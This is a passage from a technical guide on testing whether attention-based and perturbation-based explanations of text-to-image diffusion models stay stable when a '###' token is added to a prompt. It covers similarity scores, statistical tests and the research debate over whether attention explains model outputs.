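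- Relative input stability uses the relative change in the input, $\|(x-x')/x\|_p$.
- Relative representation stability uses the relative change in the model's internal features, $\|(\mathcal L_x-\mathcal L_{x'})/\mathcal L_x\|_p$.
- Relative output stability uses the change in the scores behind the predicted label, $\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p$.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the ratios on classifiers for credit, bail and income records, not on image generators. For a "###" test, a reasonable adaptation of the output version is

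$$R=\frac{\|H-H'\|/\|H\|}{\max(d(I,I'),\epsilon)},$$

where $H$ and $H'$ are the heatmaps and $d$ is an image distance such as LPIPS. The original formula divides each value of the explanation separately, which would give enormous results in the dark parts of a heatmap. The adaptation avoids this by dividing by the size of the whole map.

The ratio can still be misleading when the image hardly changes. In this invented example, the last column uses $\epsilon=0.05$:

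| Seed | Heatmap change | Image change | Ratio without a minimum | Ratio with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 400 | 8 |

Without a minimum, seed 1 looks ten times less stable than seed 2, although seed 1's heatmap barely changed. With a minimum of 0.05, seed 3 correctly stands out as the worst case, but the size of its ratio depends on the minimum chosen. The tester can set the minimum to the image change from the slightly altered starting latent, and should also report the heatmap change and the image change separately.

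A low output ratio doesn't show that the heatmap changed in the right way. For seed 2, the ratio is 2 whether the map followed the hat or moved to an empty corner. Requiring a low input ratio makes explanations insensitive to all small input changes, including those that alter the model's output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* points out this weakness in a similar measure.

### Real photographs

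Models such as Instruct-Pix2Pix take a photograph directly as input, but ordinary text-to-image models don't. To test an ordinary model's heatmap on a photograph, the tester can use inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards to find starting noise that would reproduce the photograph. Inversion needs a prompt, and small errors build up over the steps.

Zhan and colleagues found that the prompt affects how well inversion works. They compared the short prompts in PIE-Bench, a benchmark of 700 image edits, with more detailed descriptions written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The detailed prompts improved the reconstructions with all four inversion methods. With RF-Solver, for example, the average PSNR rose from 22.77 to 24.52.

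They explain this with a limit on the reconstruction error for the simplest method:

$$\|x_{\text{rec}}-x_0\|\le\frac{2C}{L}\left(e^{LT}-1\right)h.$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $x_{\text{rec}}$ is its reconstruction, $h$ is the largest step size, $T$ is the length of the path from image to noise, and $C$ measures how sharply the path curves. $L$ measures how strongly a small change in the latent can alter the model's prediction. If $T$ is 1 and $C$ stays the same, reducing $L$ from 2 to 1 lowers the limit by 46%. In their measurements, more detailed prompts gave lower estimates of $L$.

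"###" adds no detail, so these results give no reason to expect it to improve or harm inversion. Wording alone can still matter. Zeng and colleagues tried ten descriptions of a cat on a wooden table, and the average PSNR ranged from 30.34 to 54.32. The lowest-scoring description also called the table brown, so it differed in content as well as wording. Ten descriptions of a squirrel on a fence all scored poorly, between 12.78 and 17.08.

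Zhan and colleagues also found that wording can affect attention without inversion. Starting from random noise, they compared the attention maps for pairs of prompts that described an image before and after an edit. The maps differed more when they restructured the prompts to match each other less closely while keeping the same meaning. Restructuring a prompt is a larger change than adding one symbol, so this too is only indirect evidence about "###".

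The tester should invert the photograph once, with the original prompt, and use the recovered noise for both prompts. Inverting it separately with each prompt would give two different starting points, much like changing the seed. The guidance scale should also be the same for inversion and generation. When Zeng and colleagues inverted images at a scale of 1 and regenerated them at 7, their reconstruction score was 1.82, compared with 9.83 when both scales were 7 (higher is better). Before adding the symbol, the tester should check that the original prompt reproduces the photograph, because otherwise the heatmap explains a different picture.

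Replay can avoid inversion altogether. The tester encodes the photograph as a latent $x_0$ and adds noise $\epsilon$ directly, using the formula from the training of models such as Stable Diffusion:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains at step $t$. The model then receives the same noisy latents with each prompt, and the tester compares the attention maps. The latents resemble those the model saw in training, and there is no inversion error. But the heatmaps show how the model matches words to an existing photograph, which may differ from how it uses them to create a picture.

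## Score the difference between two heatmaps

The tester has to turn the difference between the two heatmaps into a number, and the choice of score can decide the result. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a patient's description. They changed two words in a complaint about heartburn and compared the LIME explanations from before and after. The similarity was 0.90 by one measure and 0.10 by another. A tester should therefore choose the score, and the values that go into it, before looking at any results.

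### Which values to compare

The main score should cover only the words that both prompts share, with the symbol's own weight reported separately.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the start token takes most of the attention, so a score that includes its map would largely compare the start token with itself. *Generate to Ground* (2025), which uses attention maps to find the parts of medical images that a text describes, excludes the start and end tokens before averaging the maps over steps, layers and tokens. A tester who averages over tokens this way also needs to exclude "###".

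Leaving the symbol out of the comparison doesn't undo its effect on the softmax, so the tester has to rescale the other weights. Let $S$ be the set of shared words. At each image location, divide each word's weight by the total for those words:

$$\hat a_w=\frac{a_w}{\sum_{v\in S}a_v}.$$

If the queries and the words' keys stay fixed, the softmax multiplier $Z/Z'$ now appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

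$$\hat a'_w=\frac{a_w\,Z/Z'}{\sum_{v\in S}a_v\,Z/Z'}=\hat a_w.$$

In the earlier "red car" example, adding the symbol reduced the attention at location B from 0.200 to 0.161 for "car" and from 0.100 to 0.081 for "red". After rescaling, the value for "car" is 0.667 in both runs. Any change that remains after rescaling must come from different word vectors or different image features.

The tester has to rescale the maps within each head and step before adding them together, because each head has its own multiplier. In the earlier example with two heads, the summed weight of "red" fell from 0.30 to 0.256 and that of "car" fell from 0.30 to 0.272. Rescaling these sums gives "red" 0.50 before and 0.485 after, so part of the softmax effect remains. Rescaling each head first and then averaging gives "red" 0.50 both before and after.

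Rescaling exaggerates small weights in places where no word gets much attention. Weights of 0.001 and 0.003 in an empty patch of sky become 0.25 and 0.75, just as weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on the car do. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the symbol at the end of the prompt, the tester can avoid this by including the start token in the total. The start token's score doesn't change either, so the multiplier still cancels, and its large share of the attention keeps the rescaled weights in the sky small. This doesn't work for FLUX, which has no stable start token.

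Some published methods rescale differently. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023), a method for making Stable Diffusion draw every object in a prompt, drops the start token and applies a second softmax to the remaining weights. With only "red" and "car" left, the second softmax turns 0.100 and 0.200 into 0.475 and 0.525, and the reduced weights into 0.480 and 0.520. This shrinks the difference between the two words' weights but doesn't remove the effect of the multiplier.

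*FRInGe* (2026), which explains image classifiers, divides each whole map by its vector length so that its robustness score reflects the map's structure and not its overall scale. In a "###" test, this corrects for even fading across the map, but not for fading that is stronger at B than at A.

SMILE's word weights don't need rescaling. They are regression coefficients that don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a weight on "###" doesn't necessarily lower the other words' weights. Some coefficients could also be negative, which would make their sum a poor divisor.

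### One pair of explanations, nine scores

The first row of weights below comes from the illustration by Dehghani and colleagues. The second row is invented.

| Prompt | could | you | please | make | this | rainy | ### |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | none |
| With "###" | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

"Rainy" stays on top, but "this" overtakes "make". The common scores describe this change very differently:

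| Score | Values compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | The two highest words | 0.33 |
| Jaccard index | Words with at least 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard index | Words with at least 0.25, counting the symbol | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | Every word present, counting the symbol | 0.86 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | Six shared words | 0.93 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | Six shared words | 0.83 |
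| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | Six shared words | 0.87 |
| Cosine similarity | Six shared words | 0.94 |
| Pearson correlation | Six shared words | 0.88 |

The top two words are "make" and "rainy" before the symbol is added and "this" and "rainy" after, so the two sets share one word out of three and the Jaccard index is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.4, "make" stays in the second set and the score doubles to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, "make" drops out and the score returns to 0.33. The score also depends on whether the symbol is counted, and at a threshold of 0.25 it would be 0.67 without the symbol. The value of 0.86 doesn't depend on the weights at all, which is the suspected problem with the published 0.85.

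Some papers report top-$k$ intersection instead. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it as the proportion of the $k$ largest features that two explanations share. If they share $m$ of $k$, the Jaccard index is $m/(2k-m)$, so an intersection of 0.5 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33. The Jaccard index also changes in large steps. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) points out that a score of 0.50 means at least a third of the words are different, yet LIME's ordinary variation between runs can sometimes be large enough to affect the score.

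On short prompts, a high Jaccard index may also be due to chance. If both explanations of a six-word prompt ranked the words at random, the average index would be 0.24 for the top two words and 0.72 for the top five, because any two sets of five words out of six share at least four. Reporting the index for several values of $k$ helps. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, reports results for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features.

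Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the words. If $d_w$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ is the number of words, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_w d_w^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

"Make" and "this" each move by one rank. "Could" and "you" start tied and each move by half a rank when the tie breaks. The squared differences add up to 2.5, so $\rho$ is $1-15/210$, or 0.93. (The formula is slightly off when there are ties, but the exact value also rounds to 0.93.) Because $\rho$ depends only on the ranks, not on the sizes of the weights, a swap between "could" and "you" would count as much as the swap between "make" and "this", even though "could" and "you" hardly matter.

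Kendall's rank correlation is the proportion of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the proportion in opposite order, adjusted for ties. Thirteen of the fifteen pairs here keep their order, one reverses and one starts tied, which gives 0.83. Other formulas go by the same name. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness* describes it as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which is 0.87 here. Burger and colleagues print a formula that counts the positions where the two ranked lists have different words. That probably explains their score of 0.10, since only "heartburn" kept its position among the six words they show.

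Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. It compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three, and so on:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}.$$

$A_{:d}$ and $B_{:d}$ are the top $d$ words of each list, $k$ is the greatest depth, and a smaller $p$ gives more weight to the first few words. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) prefers this score because it accounts for order and can compare lists of different lengths. The sum stops at $k$, so identical lists from short prompts can score well below 1. Two identical six-word lists score $1-p^6$, which is 0.98 for $p=0.5$ but only 0.47 for $p=0.9$. The table therefore shows the score divided by this maximum.

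Cosine similarity does use the sizes of the weights. For weight lists $h$ and $h'$,

$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{\sum_w h_w h'_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w h_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w h_w'^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, and the largest weights dominate it. In this example, "rainy" supplies 64% of the numerator, so the score stays at 0.94 even though the weight on "this" more than doubles. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first and gives 0.88.

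These choices can reverse a conclusion about whether explanations are stable. Burger and colleagues searched for small text changes that left a classifier's prediction unchanged but pushed the similarity of its LIME explanations below a set threshold. On short Twitter posts with a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded for 88% of texts with the Jaccard index and 7% with rank-biased overlap at $p=0.9$. They ran a separate search for each score, so the altered texts differ between the two results.

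The average absolute change is a sensible main score for word weights. It is 0.11 here, in the same units as the weights and their variation between runs. The tester should also list the change for each word, because none of the scores in the table shows that "this" rose by 0.30.

### Spatial maps that move

The same formulas apply to spatial heatmaps, with pixels in place of words. The Jaccard index measures the overlap of the two thresholded regions. With DAAM's relative cut-off, one unusually hot pixel can shrink the region, so the tester should try several cut-offs. Rank correlation is a poor choice here because most pixels are dark and their order is mostly noise.

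Overlap and cosine similarity also can't distinguish a small displacement from a large one once the regions separate. Suppose the map for "hat" is an evenly lit square of 10 by 10 pixels that slides sideways:

| Distance moved | Overlap of regions | Cosine similarity | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 5 pixels | 0.33 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 10 pixels | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 pixels | 0 | 0 | 30 |

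A transport distance, also called earth mover's distance, is a Wasserstein distance between maps, which counts the amount of heat moved times the distance it travels. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, use a version for maps of where people look in photographs:

$$\text{EMD}(P,Q)=\min_{f}\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}d_{ij}+\Big|\sum_i P_i-\sum_j Q_j\Big|\max_{i,j}d_{ij}.$$

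Here $f_{ij}$ is the heat moved from pixel $i$ of map $P$ to pixel $j$ of map $Q$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. No pixel can send more heat than it has in $P$ or receive more than it has in $Q$. The second term penalises a difference in total heat. If a map on a 64 by 64 grid starts with a total of 1 and fades by 16% without moving, this penalty alone is about 14 grid cells. The tester should scale both maps to a total of 1 before computing the distance, and report the change in total heat separately.

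Computing the transport distance is slow on large maps, so shrinking them first makes sense. A quicker alternative is the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, which *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) reports alongside top-$k$ intersection, rank correlation and cosine distance. But if the heat splits equally to the left and right, the centre of mass doesn't move, so this distance is zero even though the transport distance is not.

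*A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) treats explanation maps as probability distributions and compares them using transport distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is risky for a "###" test because it becomes very large wherever one map is nearly zero and the other is not. In tests by Bylinskii and colleagues, one person's gaze map correlated fairly well with a whole group's (0.53, compared with 0 for a blank map), but its divergence was 6.19, much worse than the blank map's 2.09.

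Their results also show why a spatial score needs a reference value for unrelated maps. Histogram intersection scales each map to a total of 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. Identical maps score 1, but a gaze map from a different photograph still scored 0.34 on average. A tester can find the equivalent value for attention heatmaps by comparing the map for "hat" with maps from unrelated prompts.

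Before scoring a word, the tester should check that the object it names appears in the image. Chefer and colleagues show an image where Stable Diffusion left out a frog that the prompt asked for, and the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. A change in such a map is weak evidence about the explanation of the finished image, so the tester should put these cases in a separate group.

### Prompts of different length

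A word's share of the attention tends to fall as a prompt gets longer, simply because there are more tokens. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, met this problem when they studied text-to-image models that draw things a prompt mentions but doesn't ask for, such as the tiger in "as fierce as a tiger". They wanted to compare short prompts with rewritten ones about five times as long. Their solution was relative attention, a token's share divided by the average share in its prompt:

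$$r_w=\frac{a_w}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n}a_v}.$$

A value of 1 means that the token gets average attention. In FLUX.1-dev, the words for the unrequested object averaged 0.90 in the original prompts and 1.33 to 1.45 in the rewritten prompts that kept those words, so the extra text did not reduce the attention they got relative to other words.

When "###" is added to the prompt, the average used to calculate relative attention should leave it out. Suppose the four words of "monkey with hat walking" get 4%, 1%, 3% and 2% of the attention. Their average is 2.5%, so "hat" has a relative attention of 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. If "###" then takes 5% and each word loses a tenth of its share, "hat" falls to 2.7% and the average of the four words falls to 2.25%, so the relative attention of "hat" is still 1.2. Including the symbol would make the average 2.8% and the relative attention of "hat" 0.96, and "hat"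 would seem to have lost importance.

Relative attention can also help judge how much attention the symbol itself gets. Huang and colleagues found that words such as "no", "imagines" and "hidden" got 60% to 76% as much attention per token as ordinary words in the three models they examined. A symbol well above that range would get more attention than many meaningful words. But the measure gives only one number per token, so it can't detect a change in where the attention falls in the image.

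### From scores to a conclusion

Ten seeds for each of ten prompts make 100 comparisons, but these aren't independent, because results from the same prompt tend to agree. In the study by Huang and colleagues, each open model made two images per prompt. If one image handled the mentioned object correctly, the other failed 20% of the time. If the object had slipped unobtrusively into one image, the other failed 90% of the time. The prompt should therefore be the unit of analysis. If the correlation between seeds within a prompt were 0.5, the 100 comparisons would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones.

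The next step is to compare the change caused by the symbol with the noise floor for the same prompt and seed. Let $D^{\#}_{is}$ be the distance between the heatmaps with and without the symbol for prompt $i$ and seed $s$, and let $D^{\text{ref}}_{is}$ be the corresponding distance when the prompt stays the same. Averaging the difference over $m$ seeds gives one number per prompt:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\left(D^{\#}_{is}-D^{\text{ref}}_{is}\right).$$

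A permutation test then measures how easily chance could produce the average of these numbers. If the symbol has no more effect than the reference change, each $\Delta_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The tester flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five prompts allow only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06. Ten prompts allow 1,024, which is enough for a useful test.

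In an invented example, ten prompts give these differences: −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.35. The mean is 0.05. An average at least this far from zero occurs in 42 of the 1,024 combinations of signs, for a p-value of 0.04. But the median is only 0.02, and one prompt accounts for most of the mean. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found a similar problem with explanations of image classifiers, where changing a random seed could change an explanation without affecting the average accuracy scores researchers usually report. Publishing every prompt's result reveals such cases.

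The mean also needs a 95% interval, which bootstrapping can provide. Each bootstrap sample draws ten prompts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats and keeping all of each prompt's seeds together. The interval spans the middle 95% of the means from thousands of these samples, and here it runs from about 0.01 to 0.12. Huang and colleagues resampled prompts in the same way.

A small or noisy test can miss a real change, so a high p-value would not show that the heatmap is stable. To claim stability, the tester should decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, perhaps the change that an added "is" causes, and check that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the largest acceptable change were 0.05, the invented result would be inconclusive about stability, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

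The tester should also choose the main score and the words in advance. In the "rainy" example, the weight for "this" rose by 0.30. If the weights varied independently and normally with the spread reported for Instruct-Pix2Pix, a given word would change by at least that much in about a tenth of repeat comparisons, but at least one of the six words would in nearly half.

### What to report

Another researcher needs the following details to repeat the test:

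- every prompt, with the symbol's position and the tokens that the software produced
- the model and software versions, seeds, number of steps and guidance scale
- for spatial heatmaps, which layers, heads and steps went into each map, which special tokens the tester dropped, and whether rescaling came before or after summing
- for word weights, the number of shortened prompts, how the tester chose them, and any that a filter removed
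- whether the symbol counted in the score, and the $k$ or threshold behind any set
- the exact formula for the score, including its treatment of ties
- the noise floor, the image change and the result for each prompt, including any runs left out
- the mean difference with its interval, and the limit for an acceptable change

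## Judge what the result says about the explanation

A heatmap can be correct or wrong whether or not it changes when "###" is added to the prompt. A tester therefore has to interpret any change in the heatmap together with any change in the image.

### The four outcomes

In this table, "unchanged" means no more change than the noise floor.

| Image | Heatmap | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model ignores the symbol and the heatmap correctly stays the same, or the heatmap hardly responds to anything |
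| Unchanged | Changed | The heatmap is unstable, or the model produced the same picture by a different route |
| Changed | Changed | The heatmap followed the new picture, or it changed for an unrelated reason |
| Changed | Unchanged | The picture changed somewhere that has nothing to do with the word, or the heatmap missed the change |

When neither changes, the heatmap has passed, but the pass counts only if the "clock tower" prompt did change it.

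An unchanged image with a changed heatmap looks like the clearest failure, but the softmax alone can produce it. Suppose the symbol takes a share $a$ of the attention at one location and has the value $v$, and that nothing else changes. If $o$ was the location's weighted average before, the new average is

$$o'=(1-a)\,o+a\,v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad o'-o=a\,(v-o).$$

If $v$ is close to $o$, the layer's output hardly changes, but every word loses a fraction $a$ of its weight. With $a=0.05$, all the word maps dim by 5% at that location even though the picture stays the same. Rescaling over the words the two prompts share removes this effect. If the maps still differ afterwards, the model may be taking more information about the hat from another token, such as the end token, and an accurate heatmap would show that change.

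When both the picture and the heatmap change, the tester needs the coverage check from the free run, which shows whether the heatmap for "hat" still covers the hat in the new picture. If it does, the result is not evidence against the heatmap.

When the image changes, an unchanged spatial heatmap for "hat" is a failure if the hat moved, but correct if only the sky changed. Unchanged word weights can also be correct. For example, if "###" added the same grain to every edited image, the distances that SMILE measures might hardly change.

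### Why stability and faithfulness come apart

A method that always highlights the last noun in the prompt, without using the image model at all, would get a perfect stability score for any model. For "monkey with hat walking", it would give "hat" a weight of 1 and every other word 0, and adding "###" anywhere, any number of times, wouldn't change those weights. It would also pass the "clock tower" comparison, because the last noun changes from "clock" to "tower". It would fail with the "underwater" prompt, where the last noun is still "clock", but a method that highlighted the last word of any kind, ignoring symbols, would pass that too.

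Tang and colleagues evaluated DAAM against several baselines, one of which marked the whole image for every word. That map stays the same whatever is added to the prompt, and its average overlap with the correct regions was about 20%.

A faithful heatmap can also fail the test. Suppose the "hat" token supplies 80% of the information about the hat that reaches the image, and the end token supplies the rest. In "monkey with hat walking ###", the symbol comes after "hat", so CLIP's encoder can mix information about the hat into the symbol's vector. If the model then gets half of its information about the hat from the symbol's position and only 40% from "hat", a faithful map for "hat" has to fade. A map that stayed the same would pass the test but be wrong. Something like this could happen, since some models already keep information about the picture in padding and template tokens.

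### Earlier work on fragile explanations

The idea behind the "###" test comes from research on classifiers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations, provided the model's prediction doesn't change much. They measured this with the largest ratio they could find near an input $x$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

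where $f$ is the explanation and $x'$ is a slightly altered input. In one example, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff almost invisibly. The classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the explanations were remarkably different. Methods that work by altering the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than methods based on gradients. That is a reason to expect some instability from SMILE, which builds on LIME.

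No single value of their ratio is good in every case, so they used it only to compare methods. The same caution applies to the 0.85 that Dehghani and colleagues reported, because they gave no value for another explanation method to compare it with.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to photographs that would alter the explanation but not the predicted label. They tested three explanation methods on 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. As a baseline, they shifted every pixel up or down at random by a small fixed amount. This is closer to adding "###", because nobody chose the change for its effect. At a shift of 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, on average. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so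 a score based on shape would have made the explanations look more stable.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the explanation methods were broken. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is to each pixel at one particular input, and after a small change $\delta$ the map changes by roughly

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $S$ is the network's score for the label and $H$ describes how sharply that score curves. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map never changes. In a strongly curved network, both maps can be correct and still look very different. The instability then belongs to the network, which is also a possible reading of a spatial heatmap that changes with "###".

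Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ruled that reading out by construction. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted its first layer to cancel the shift:

$$w^{\top}(x+m)+(b-w^{\top}m)=w^{\top}x+b.$$

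Here $m$ is the shift, $w$ holds the layer's weights and $b$ is its bias. The two networks give the same output for every image, so any difference between their explanations comes from the explanation method. Plain gradients gave identical maps, but multiplying the gradient by the input did not. Integrated gradients, which compares the image with a reference image, gave identical maps with a black reference but not with a reference of zeros. When the shift was a chequered pattern instead of a constant, the maps differed with the black reference too, and the pattern appeared in the explanation.

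A tester can build a similar exact test for cross-attention. Inside each cross-attention layer, duplicate the "hat" token's key and value, and subtract $\ln 2$ from the score of each copy. If the exponentiated score was $s$, each copy now has $s/2$, so the softmax sum $Z$ is unchanged and

$$\frac{s/2}{Z}v+\frac{s/2}{Z}v=\frac{s}{Z}v.$$

Every layer's output and the image stay the same, but the map for the first "hat" has half as much heat. Rescaling over the shared words doesn't fully restore that heat, while adding the two copies' maps does. Adding "###" doesn't guarantee the same outputs or image, because nothing cancels its effect on the model.

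Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the opposite check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and also trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels. An explanation that depends on what the model learned should change a lot. Plain gradient maps did, while maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. The last-noun method would fail this check. For a spatial heatmap, the tester could randomise the cross-attention weights and replay the saved latents, so that the model still processes a recognisable picture.

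The stability ratios of Agarwal and colleagues can't expose the last-noun method, because its explanation doesn't change and the ratio is zero.

### The case for attention maps

The main evidence for DAAM is that its maps cover the right objects. Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate 100 images from ordinary captions and another 100 from captions with the nouns swapped around. They outlined by hand every object in the images that matched a countable noun in the caption, then compared the outlines with black-and-white DAAM maps. The score is the average Jaccard index of the two regions, expressed as a percentage.

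| Method | Ordinary captions | Swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image marked | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, cut-off at 40% of the highest heat | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines | 71.6 | 70.9 |

DAAM did better than STEGO without any training for the task, although it had the advantage of having access to the prompt. It also performed nearly as well on odd combinations of objects as on ordinary ones.

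For other kinds of words, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,800 word-prompt pairs and had three people rate how well each map reflected its word. Nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", and numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". The results exclude any word that a rater considered too abstract, such as "the". Those are the words most like "###", so the ratings give little idea of what a good map for a meaningless token would look like.

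Both experiments measure whether a map looks right, not whether it is faithful.

The map also depends on which attention heads it includes. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) scored each of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for its relevance to animals. They made maps from the most relevant heads and compared them with DAAM's on 100 images of ten animals, using outlines from another model as the correct answer.

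| Cut-off | All 128 heads (DAAM) | Best 20 | Best 30 | Best 40 | Worst 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.665 |
| 0.4 | 0.754 | 0.700 | 0.777 | 0.741 | 0.617 |
| 0.5 | 0.626 | 0.539 | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.465 |

With 30 heads, the selected maps beat DAAM at every cut-off. This advantage is fragile, because the maps were worse than DAAM throughout with 20 heads, and the researchers chose 30 using the same images. The large gap between the best and worst heads is more convincing. It shows that DAAM's total mixes heads that track the object with heads that track it much less closely. For a "###" test, a map from 30 heads is likely to be more sensitive, because a change in one head counts about four times as much in an average of 30 as in an average of 128.

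Stronger support comes from experiments that change the attention and check how the image changes. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, multiplied the word maps by −2 in one head after another. In an image of a copper object, the copper look was gone after they altered the 11 heads most relevant to materials, but when they started with the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had altered 71. They also strengthened and weakened heads to correct misreadings of words with two meanings, such as "Apple" for the company, which cut the share of misread prompts from 63.0% to 15.9%.

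*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that removing one head's attention to the words for a spatial relation reduced the model's accuracy at placing objects from 67% to 33%. Removing the same attention from other heads had almost no effect. So the weights in some heads help to cause the picture, but a map that adds up every head could hide a change in one of them.

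### The case against

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) is the best-known criticism, and it concerns models that process text. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient-based measures of each word's importance and often found little correlation. They also found very different attention weights that gave practically the same prediction. If two sets of weights lead to the same output, it's hard to see why either should count as the explanation.

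In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the model fixed. The weights in a trained model can't vary that freely. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete alternative models, and found that the weights from these models were less useful to a simpler model than the original weights. They concluded that the earlier results didn't rule out attention as an explanation, and that whether it counts as one depends on what someone wants from an explanation.

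The argument applies only partly to image models. The duplicated "hat" token shows that different attention weights can produce exactly the same picture. Something similar may happen naturally in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the padding vectors are nearly identical and attention could move among them with little effect. But the content of an image also has a location, and DAAM's overlap scores provide evidence about where things appear, which Jain and Wallace's text models couldn't provide.

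Attention weights also leave out the values. If a token with weight $A_i$ and value $V_i$ disappears while the other weights stay fixed, the layer's output changes by $A_iV_i$. *ETC* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses this to justify attention as a practical measure of importance, but notes that the result doesn't establish exact causes once the model recalculates everything. Values can also reverse a ranking based on weights alone. In an invented example, a start token with a weight of 0.90 and a value of size 0.1 contributes 0.09, while "hat", with a weight of 0.05 and a value of size 4, contributes 0.20. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Bae, Jo and colleagues, looked for meaning in the path that carries the values and concluded that concepts occupy a small number of directions there.

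The objection from Styborski and colleagues, that the text encoder mixes the words before cross-attention receives them, also counts against attention maps. They call their alternative a semantic sensitivity map:

$$\text{SSM}_n=\mathbb E\left[\left\|\epsilon(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{\Delta n})\right\|^2_{\text{ch}}\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise for the latent $z_t$ at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $c_{\Delta n}$ is the encoded prompt with a random token in place of token $n$. Summing the squared differences over the latent's channels gives one number per location, which is then averaged over many random replacements.

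For "a puppy wearing a hat", the sensitivity maps showed the puppy and the hat more clearly than the attention maps did. The maps were compared by eye, without the overlap scores that Tang and colleagues reported for DAAM, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The random replacements also add their own content, so if "tractor" replaces "hat", part of the measured change comes from the model drawing a tractor.

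Sensitivity maps can still help when a "###" test changes DAAM's map for "hat" but not the picture. If the sensitivity map for "hat" is the same with and without the symbol, on the same latents, the word's effect probably hasn't changed and the attention map is misleading. If the sensitivity map changes too, the model is using the word differently. With 20 replacements, each sensitivity map takes 21 predictions per step, compared with one for an attention map.

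Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes cross-attention in diffusion transformers, the newer design behind Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, as an open area of research.

### Remove a word and check the region

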